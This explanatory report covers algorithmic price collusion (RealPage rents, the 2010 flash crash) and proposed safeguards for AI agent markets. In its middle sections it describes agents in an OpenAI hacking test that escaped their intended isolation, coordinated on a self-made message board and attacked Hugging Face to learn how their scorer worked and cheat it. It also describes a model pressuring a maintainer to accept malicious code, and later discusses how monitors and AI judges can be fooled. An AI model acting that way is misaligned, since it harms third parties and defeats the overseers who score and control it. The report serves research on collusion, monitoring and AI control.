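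Even simple pricing rules can produce absurd prices. Brown and MacKay describe two Amazon sellers of the same book. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the rival's price, and the other at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round of adjustments raised both prices by about 27%, and the book eventually cost nearly $24 million, which would take about 52 rounds from a starting price of $100. Each rule makes some sense if the rival's price doesn't change, but neither program checked whether anyone would pay the resulting price.

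### Landlords that share software

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimated that landlords used it for nearly one in four rental homes in US multifamily buildings. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's products used confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. The department also alleged that rules in the software, called guardrails, tended to push rents above the competitive level.

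Landlords who use the same pricing software can end up charging similar rents without watching one another or learning to retaliate, because a single supplier sees data from several competitors and advises all of them. Economists call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement.

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied rents and occupancy between 2005 and 2019. Pricing software made rents respond more to the market, with lower rents in downturns and higher ones in recoveries. Of the models of landlord behaviour they compared, the one that best fitted the data had landlords who used the same software maximising their joint profit. This raised the average markup by $25 a month per home across 4.2 million homes, or about $1.3 billion a year.

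Rents could also rise because landlords have better information. If software shows every landlord that demand is growing, each may raise its rent independently. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to separate this effect from collusion in a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*. Harrington (2024) instead proposes a test for whether firms coordinated their decisions to adopt the software. The adopters' average price should rise as more firms adopt if they coordinated, but not if they adopted independently. For example, if adopters charged an average of $1,500 when three landlords in a city used the software and $1,560 when eight did, that would point to coordination, provided that nothing else had changed.

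The US government sued RealPage in 2024 and settled in November 2025. Under the settlement, the software generally can't use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents. RealPage can train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases. Any limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases. A monitor will oversee the company for three years. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's approval in May 2026. Competing landlords can still use the same software, so those in similar circumstances may still receive similar advice.

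Renters brought a separate class action, and in October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). That equals about three and a half months of extra rent at Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of $105 million a month. The settling companies listed on the official settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*) are landlords and do not include RealPage. They deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right.

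Other cases continue. Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States* reports that another landlord settled. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge cancelled the March 2027 trial date for the District of Columbia's lawsuit against RealPage and several landlords.

Courts usually treat direct price-fixing as automatically illegal. In the renters' case, the judge instead decided to apply the "rule of reason", under which a court weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) lists the judge's reasons: landlords had started using the software at different times, had not communicated directly, had not handed all their decisions to it, and had no way of enforcing an agreement. Most of these could easily be true of AI service sellers that bought pricing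 advice from the same supplier. But if AI agents set the prices themselves, a court might be less inclined to accept that sellers were free to ignore the advice.

The field studies describe four ways software can raise prices, but only the petrol case provides evidence that programs learned to do so.

| How prices rise | Main case | Estimated effect | Who chose the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs stop undercutting each other | German petrol | Margins up almost 40% where all stations adopt | Probably the programs |
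| Competitors use the same adviser | US rents | $25 a month per home | RealPage and landlords |
| A fast seller reacts to slow ones | Allergy medicines | Prices up 5% in a fitted model | Retailers |
| A program raises its price and waits for rivals to follow | Online merchants | Prices up 11.4% in small markets | Designers of the software |

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the official report by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how trading programs with narrow jobs made the fall much worse.

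At 2:32 pm, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts only briefly, bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them with each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

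The selling program sold faster as this activity raised the trading volume. Suppose high-frequency traders raise the volume from 20,000 contracts a minute to 60,000 by trading the same contracts repeatedly. A program that sells 9% of the volume will increase its sales from 1,800 contracts a minute to 5,400, even though no new long-term buyers have appeared. The company sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size that took price and time into account had lasted more than five hours.

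The fall spread to individual shares as many automated traders stopped trading. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from the shares' values moments earlier, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The fall in the E-Mini ended when the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return.

The regulators' account explains the crash without assuming that any of these programs cooperated or aimed to cause it. One trader, Navinder Sarao, may have deliberately made it worse. In 2015, US prosecutors charged him with placing large orders that day that he intended to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty to market manipulation. Even so, most of the programs were following their instructions. The short pause stopped them from reacting to one another, which preventing collusion would not have done.

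### Agents that joined forces without permission

These programs all set prices or placed orders, but they did not hire one another. Trade between AI agents still seemed rare in 2026, judging by Reid and colleagues' study and Anthropic's trial, where deals totaled just over $4,000. Neither is an estimate of all trade between agents, and sales of AI services to people and companies do not measure that trade.

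But agents have started working together when nobody wanted them to. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. It intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated on a message board they had set up themselves. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

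Many of these agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, but they still wanted a passing score. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could trick it. Stealing answers seems to have been less important. They believed the scorer would check whether they had cheated, but OpenAI was not using such a check. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help them cheat and because they tended to help agents they regarded as peers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

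The agents also divided up the work. During its active periods, one agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and recipients often passed parts of their work to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. This goes further than the collusion in the pricing models, where each seller takes part only because it expects to profit. But recruiters often looked for agents with little computing budget left, or told recruits that their own scores were already lost, so the sacrifice may have seemed small.

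Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it. Most of the agents on the board stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from one week. Most transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the team relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that the analysing agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and it could not rule out that they had presented a misleading picture. The main counts are more certain than the account of motives because they are based partly on the messages themselves.

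### What the incident shows about collusion

The attack shows that a large number of agents is not enough to prevent collusion. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of reporting the others, the chance that none would do so would have been about 6 in a million. Yet Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, found no public evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group. The agents' choices were not independent. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one unreleased OpenAI model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so they were likely to find similar arguments persuasive. METR noticed that they often understood very short messages that seemed to lack essential context, perhaps because they ran on the same or similar models.

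The agents' similarity was only one of the reasons they came together. They also had similar tasks and problems, and one agent's success took nothing away from the others. By contrast, in Anthropic's experiment with three copies of a model on one machine, conflicting instructions led the copies to sabotage one another. Training may also have contributed, since an OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain situations. No comparable group of agents from different developers took the same test, so we cannot tell from this incident how much diversity would have helped.

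The incident is also weak evidence about whether sellers in a market would collude. The agents all worked for one company and did not compete for customers or sell to one another. A seller that exposes a rival's cheating might win that rival's business, while an ExploitGym agent could expect no such reward. But a market would also give agents more legitimate reasons to communicate, and agents that met repeatedly could build trust. The incident is better evidence about the risk of running many copies of one model on shared systems, which could also happen in a market.

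Anderson also describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated, without permission, with agents from other test runs through public code repositories. During the tests, Mythos 5 also pressured a volunteer software maintainer to accept malicious code. Anderson considers the coordination less serious than in the OpenAI case.

### Safe members and unsafe groups

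Anderson argues from these incidents that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups. In the off-switch models, agents that each accept correction can resist it together. A monitor may find nothing wrong with any single agent's work when the harm comes from the combination. A group may also have dangerous abilities that none of its members has. OpenAI's agents shared discoveries, which let some of them do things they might not have managed alone.

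The incidents support this argument only in part. Anderson thinks the agents probably found the message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have made existing misbehaviour worse rather than corrupting well-behaved agents. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking requests, so it is harder to tell how a group with normal safeguards would behave. In an Anthropic test, groups of agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as agents working alone when both processed the same amount of text. Anderson expects groups to have a larger advantage in real attacks, where they can act in parallel before defenders respond.

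Anderson also warns that misbehaviour can spread suddenly even if no agent has a lasting hidden goal. A persuasive message or something in a shared work environment could affect many copies of a model at once. A monitor running on the same model might be affected too, so Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family. One study of how misaligned ideas spread between agents found the risk easy to reduce for now. However, Anderson notes that the ideas that would spread most easily in practice may be hard to reproduce in laboratory tests.

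The prediction that groups will tend towards more ambitious goals than their members have has weaker support. Anderson reasons that agents with ambitious goals need more help and will therefore recruit more partners. OpenAI's agents did seek help after getting stuck, but in the week METR studied they stayed focused on passing their test.

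## Trials of market rules meant to prevent collusion and loss of control

If agents that are safe alone can form an unsafe group, some safeguards have to apply to the market as a whole. Tomašev and colleagues make the fullest such proposal, which builds on *Virtual Agent Economies*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. They want four layers of protection: rules for trading, safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation. One layer can stop what another misses if the two fail for different reasons, but that is less likely when the agents and their monitors run on the same model.

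### Rules for a supervised market

The agents would trade in a market insulated from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Complete separation would be safest but would leave the market with little to do, so Tomašev and colleagues propose controlled gateways. Agents would receive outside data through approved channels, and people would check payments and other consequential actions before they took effect. Each agent would also register a role, such as data analyst, which would determine the tools and databases it could use.

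Every agent, including those created by other agents, would have an identity that it could not forge, tied to a verified legal owner. Without verified ownership, companies could evade limits on concentration. For example, if nobody were allowed to control more than 10% of the market's computing power, a company could register ten agents under different names, give each 5%, and control half of it.

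Agents would pay for harm they cause to others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with repetitive summaries makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. Under the proposal, it would pay a high fee for text that was 95% redundant and a low fee for new, verifiable information. Tomašev and colleagues note that redundancy is sometimes useful, so the fee would have to depend on the database. They also consider a tiny tax on every interaction to discourage agents from flooding one another with requests.

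Circuit breakers would slow or stop trade when activity surged, much like the five-second pause that ended the fall in E-Mini prices in 2010. A small surge might only raise fees or limit requests for the agents involved, while a severe one would halt all non-essential trade until overseers had identified the problem. Since agents could learn to stay just below a fixed trigger, Tomašev and colleagues want some triggers to be secret and change over time.

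They argue that a market with such rules might be easier to govern than a single general agent, because people can regulate visible transactions even without understanding what happens inside a model. But they report no experiments and say many of the measures still need development.

### How large a deposit has to be

Before taking on high-stakes work, an agent would also pay a deposit into an account it could not withdraw from. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to the injured party or an insurance pool.

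Suppose cheating gains an agent 100 and the overseer catches 20% of cheats. If a cheater keeps the gain only when it escapes detection, cheating is worth on average

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × deposit

This is zero when the deposit is 400, so cheating is unprofitable only if the deposit is larger. If the cheater keeps the gain even when caught, the first term becomes 100 and the deposit must exceed 500. *Institutional AI* uses the second condition, which requires the expected penalty to be at least as large as the gain from colluding.

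Deposits must be larger when detection is poor. If the overseer catches only 2% of cheats, the first kind of deposit must exceed 4,900. If the overseer also wrongly condemns 1% of honest jobs, a deposit of 4,900 costs an honest agent an average of 49 per job, compared with 4 for a deposit of 400. Large deposits would also keep out small newcomers, which are one of the main threats to a cartel.

There is little direct evidence on deposits. Cahyono cites one experiment in which deposits reduced collusion among embodied AI agents, which act through a physical or simulated body.

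### A written ban and an enforced one

*Institutional AI* tested whether telling agents not to collude is enough to stop them. It used Lin and colleagues' game, in which two firms choose how much of two goods to make. Six pairs of agents played the game, three with the same model as both firms and three with different models. Each pair played 15 times under each of three sets of rules, for 90 runs per set.

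The first set had no rules against collusion. In the second, the prompt included a notice that prohibited collusion, market division and output restrictions. In the third, a program without a language model checked for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a good or both firms changing their output together. It first issued a warning, then fined a firm 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and could finally suspend the firm. Each firm could see both firms' standing and how to improve its own.

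In the paper, each run received a score from 0 (no sign of market division) to 4 (severe division). A run counted as severe if, for example, one good made up more than about 84% of a firm's output, compared with 64% under ordinary competition.

| Rules | Average score | Strong or severe division | Severe division |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 71% | 50% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 69% | 44% |
| Enforced rules | 1.82 | 24% | 6% |

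Enforcement lowered the score for all six pairs. The written ban had little effect overall, and the score for two GPT-5 Mini firms rose from 2.93 to 3.60, though the difference could be due to chance. The enforcement program acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. It seems to have restrained the firms by penalising them repeatedly, as the threat of punishment alone was rarely enough.

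The score has a serious weakness, because it measures the same market division that the program punishes. Two firms that each made 30 units of both goods would sell them at 70, the monopoly price for the cheaper-to-make good, and still score 0. The program might detect that their output was nearly identical, but the score would not show it. Average profits fell by 16%, which suggests that the firms lost some of their advantage, but fines probably account for part of that fall. The detector could also flag ordinary specialisation by narrow services.

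### Fines, damages and a third seller

Fines reduced collusion much less in the price-setting games of *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026). A language model acting as a warden fined two or three sellers that ran on the same model. The fines were generally a few percent of total profit. They had only a minor effect on collusion, and with some prompts they did not reduce it at all. They were far smaller than the fines in *Institutional AI*, which may explain the different results, but the two papers also used different games and enforcers.

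Garra compared three remedies in the simulated market with two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers. The first was a warning in the prompt that the market was monitored. The second deducted expected damages from each seller's profit without telling the seller why:

profit shown to the seller = actual profit − probability of detection × accumulated overcharges

Both the probability and the overcharges increase if prices stay high. The formula draws on a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which damages lower the price a cartel eventually settles on but fixed fines do not. A fixed fine is the same however large the overcharge, so it gives a cartel that has accepted the risk no reason to charge less.

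The third remedy added a seller that charged random prices around 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The table shows how far prices were above the competitive level, as a share of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. A negative number means prices were below the competitive level. The first prompt is the one that had led to higher prices in Fish and colleagues' experiments.

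| Remedy | Price, first prompt | Distance, first prompt | Distance, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 57% | −17% |
| Warning | 1.58 | 24% | −4% |
| Hidden damages | 1.51 | 8% | −9% |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | −37% | −57% |

The damages removed most of the overcharge, although they took less than 5% of the sellers' profit by the end. An unexplained penalty had hardly any effect in Cahyono's checking experiment, but that experiment allowed only four rounds to respond, while Garra's sellers had 300. These estimates are rough because there were only seven runs for each prompt and remedy.

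Damages would also be harder to calculate in a real market, because a regulator would have to estimate the competitive and monopoly prices, which Garra could calculate from the demand formula. The third seller had the largest effect, but Garra points out that it has to be a real business that can serve customers, and that prices below the competitive level may not be a sensible target. Random pricing doesn't always help customers either, as shown by the earlier example of a random seller facing a learner.

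### Deciding which sellers customers see

An online marketplace can influence prices by showing customers the sellers that cut theirs, without fining anyone. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform design when sellers use pricing algorithms*, studied such rules in theory and in simulations with Q-learning sellers.

A display rule that hides the more expensive seller could work by making it more profitable to undercut a rival. In the market studied by Calvano and colleagues, if both sellers charge the monopoly price of 1.93, each earns about 33.7 per 100 customers. Normally, a seller that cut its price to 1.92 would earn only slightly more, about 34.2, because many customers would still prefer its rival's product. If the marketplace hid the rival, the seller would earn 53.3.

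But the sellers could respond by taking turns being cheaper, switching every round. If the visible seller charged 1.80, each seller would earn an average of 27.6 per round, more than the 22.3 they would earn by competing without the rule. Customers would have only one product to choose from.

Johnson and colleagues found that simple rules can in theory help customers considerably, even if sellers are infinitely patient and trying to collude. In the simulations, however, the marketplace sometimes needed rules that depended on past behaviour and treated sellers unequally to stop the programs from rotating customers between them and sharing the profits. For example, a marketplace could keep showing the last round's cheaper seller unless its rival beat it by a clear margin. Such rules would give the marketplace's owner considerable power over which businesses succeed.

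The right rule may also depend on sellers' costs, which the marketplace usually doesn't know. *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) describes a way for a learning system to choose the rule. The system has to commit to one rule for sellers with different costs, and the Q-learning sellers then adapt to that rule.

### Auditing a seller's regret

A regulator that cannot redesign a market can still examine a seller's records. Lee and Park found that reading an agent's stated reasoning is not enough. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) therefore proposes an audit based on prices and sales. The audit measures calibrated regret (the paper's name for swap regret), which is how much more a seller could have earned by consistently replacing each of its prices with a better one.

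The audit uses this stricter measure, calibrated regret, because a seller with private information can pass a simpler test while colluding. In one of Hartline and colleagues' examples, a seller can recognise customers who will pay at most 0.50 for either seller's product. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same price as its rival. It passes the simpler test because no single price for all customers would have earned it more. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret detects this.

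For every round, the auditor needs the price, the quantity sold, and the probability that the program assigned to each possible price. The seller does not have to reveal its code or its rivals' prices. Suppose a program charges 15 in one round out of ten and sells 100 units whenever it does. To estimate average sales at that price, the auditor multiplies those sales by ten and counts zero for the other nine rounds, which gives the correct average of 100 units. Most of the language-model sellers in the pricing experiments chose a single price each round instead of assigning probabilities to possible prices, so they would need changes to produce this record.

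The original audit required sellers to try every permitted price. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop this requirement and make the assumption least favourable to the seller, that an untried price would have sold as much as the nearest lower price it tried, or would have won the whole market if it tried nothing lower. In the game with 100 customers, a seller that always charged 20 and served half of them would fail, because the auditor would assume that 19 would have attracted all 100. A seller that always charged the competitive price of 10 would also fail, because the auditor would assume that it could have sold as much at 20. Even a competitive seller therefore has to try other prices to pass the audit.

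The proof that the audit is reliable requires a lot of data. A sufficient number of rounds is

2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × highest price / r)² × (1/π + 1)²

where k is the number of prices, α the permitted chance of error, r the regret the auditor tolerates, and π the lowest probability of any price in use. With ten prices up to 1, a tolerance of 0.05, a 5% chance of error and a lowest probability of 1%, this comes to about 6.8 billion rounds. A seller that changed its price every second would need more than 200 years. This is a worst-case guarantee, and Hartline and colleagues got informative results from a million simulated rounds, but they consider the audit best suited to online markets with frequent sales.

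Passing the audit certifies a particular record of prices, not the program behind it. A program that tosses a coin to decide whether to collude will pass if it happens to compete. The audit would fail the random seller in the earlier example but pass the learner it exploited. If all sellers have low calibrated regret at their true costs, prices approach a competitive equilibrium.

The audit misses high prices that would make sense for a seller with higher costs. Hartline and colleagues demonstrated this with two Q-learning sellers whose costs were 0.1 and 0.2. The competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55, but the sellers usually settled on 0.60 and 0.65. At its true cost of 0.1, the first seller's regret was about 0.012, so it would fail an audit with a limit of 0.006. But if the auditor accepted that its cost might be 0.3, its regret would be only about 0.003 and it would pass. Hartline and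 colleagues suggest requiring outside suppliers of pricing software to record the costs that sellers enter. An AI service that rents its model could also show the auditor its bills.

The audit also misses sellers that ignore information favoring lower prices. A hotel that charges the same price all week could pass even if it knows demand is weak on Sundays. Conversely, a seller that isn't colluding may fail because its pricing program is badly designed. Hartline and colleagues reply that good pricing programs are widely available and that a profit-seeking firm has no sound reason to use a bad one.

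### High prices without an agreement in law

In the United States, sellers do not violate the Sherman Act, the main law against price-fixing, merely by reaching high prices without an agreement. Hartline and colleagues explain that the Supreme Court described this practice, known as tacit collusion, as "not in itself unlawful" in 1993. Courts can infer an agreement if similar prices come with other evidence that firms did not act independently. One reason the law requires an agreement is that a court would struggle to order a firm to ignore how its rivals might react. A company that supplied competing sellers with a program it knew would raise prices would be in a much weaker legal position than two sellers whose programs learned to stop undercutting each other.

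EU law similarly prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between firms but generally lets a firm adapt its prices to what it sees its rivals doing. The RealPage settlement likewise did not prohibit high rents. San Francisco was stricter, banning automated rent-setting in 2024.

Hartline and colleagues want to replace such bans with a requirement that every pricing program pass their audit. Failing the audit would be illegal in itself, as price-fixing is, while courts would decide case by case which costs were plausible. No one would have to prove an agreement, but some accidental overpricing would become illegal.

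### Who supervises the market

Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so safer agents may lose business to cheaper ones. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates for which clients would pay extra. Suppose a certified service charges 12 and its errors cost the client 1 on average, while an uncertified one charges 10 and its errors cost 5. A client that trusts the certificate will choose the certified service, but if the errors harm somebody else instead, the client will choose the cheaper one. The market would then have to exclude uncertified agents, charge them for the harm or make them buy insurance. Tomašev and colleagues propose versions of all three but acknowledge that nobody can always estimate the risks of a complex task in advance.

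The judges and overseers could also become targets. An AI judge that decides whether an agent loses its deposit might follow instructions that the agent has hidden in its work. Tomašev and colleagues want independent organisations to supply the judges and test them strictly. A company or group of agents that captured the central registry could do more damage, because it could switch off safeguards or use them against rivals. Tomašev and colleagues accept that enforcement needs some central control and that this invites capture. They call for institutions that keep the overseers accountable, but do not specify how these institutions would work.

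They would also hide the details of monitoring from the agents, whereas *Institutional AI* publishes its rules and penalties so that agents can see why complying is in their interest. Both approaches have drawbacks. *Institutional AI* acknowledges that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds, while OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly to find out how a hidden scoring system worked. A market could publish its rules and penalties but keep secret which transactions it will inspect, as tax authorities do.

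Insulating a market involves a similar trade-off, because every gateway that makes it useful is also a possible escape route. Tomašev and colleagues suggest starting with narrow, well-defined uses and testing several designs before connecting a market more widely. Even keeping a test market isolated could be hard, since OpenAI failed to isolate its agents.

Human approval becomes impractical as trade grows. If agents request 1,000 approvals an hour and each takes two minutes, the market needs about 33 people working without a break. Capable agents might also deliberately overwhelm or mislead the reviewers. Tomašev and colleagues say automated monitors could do most of the checking and refer difficult cases to trained people. If the monitors referred 1% of requests, one person could handle them, but the other 990 each hour would depend on the monitors. Weaker AI systems might be able to supervise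 stronger ones, but Tomašev and colleagues say this needs more research, especially for groups of agents that approach general capability together.
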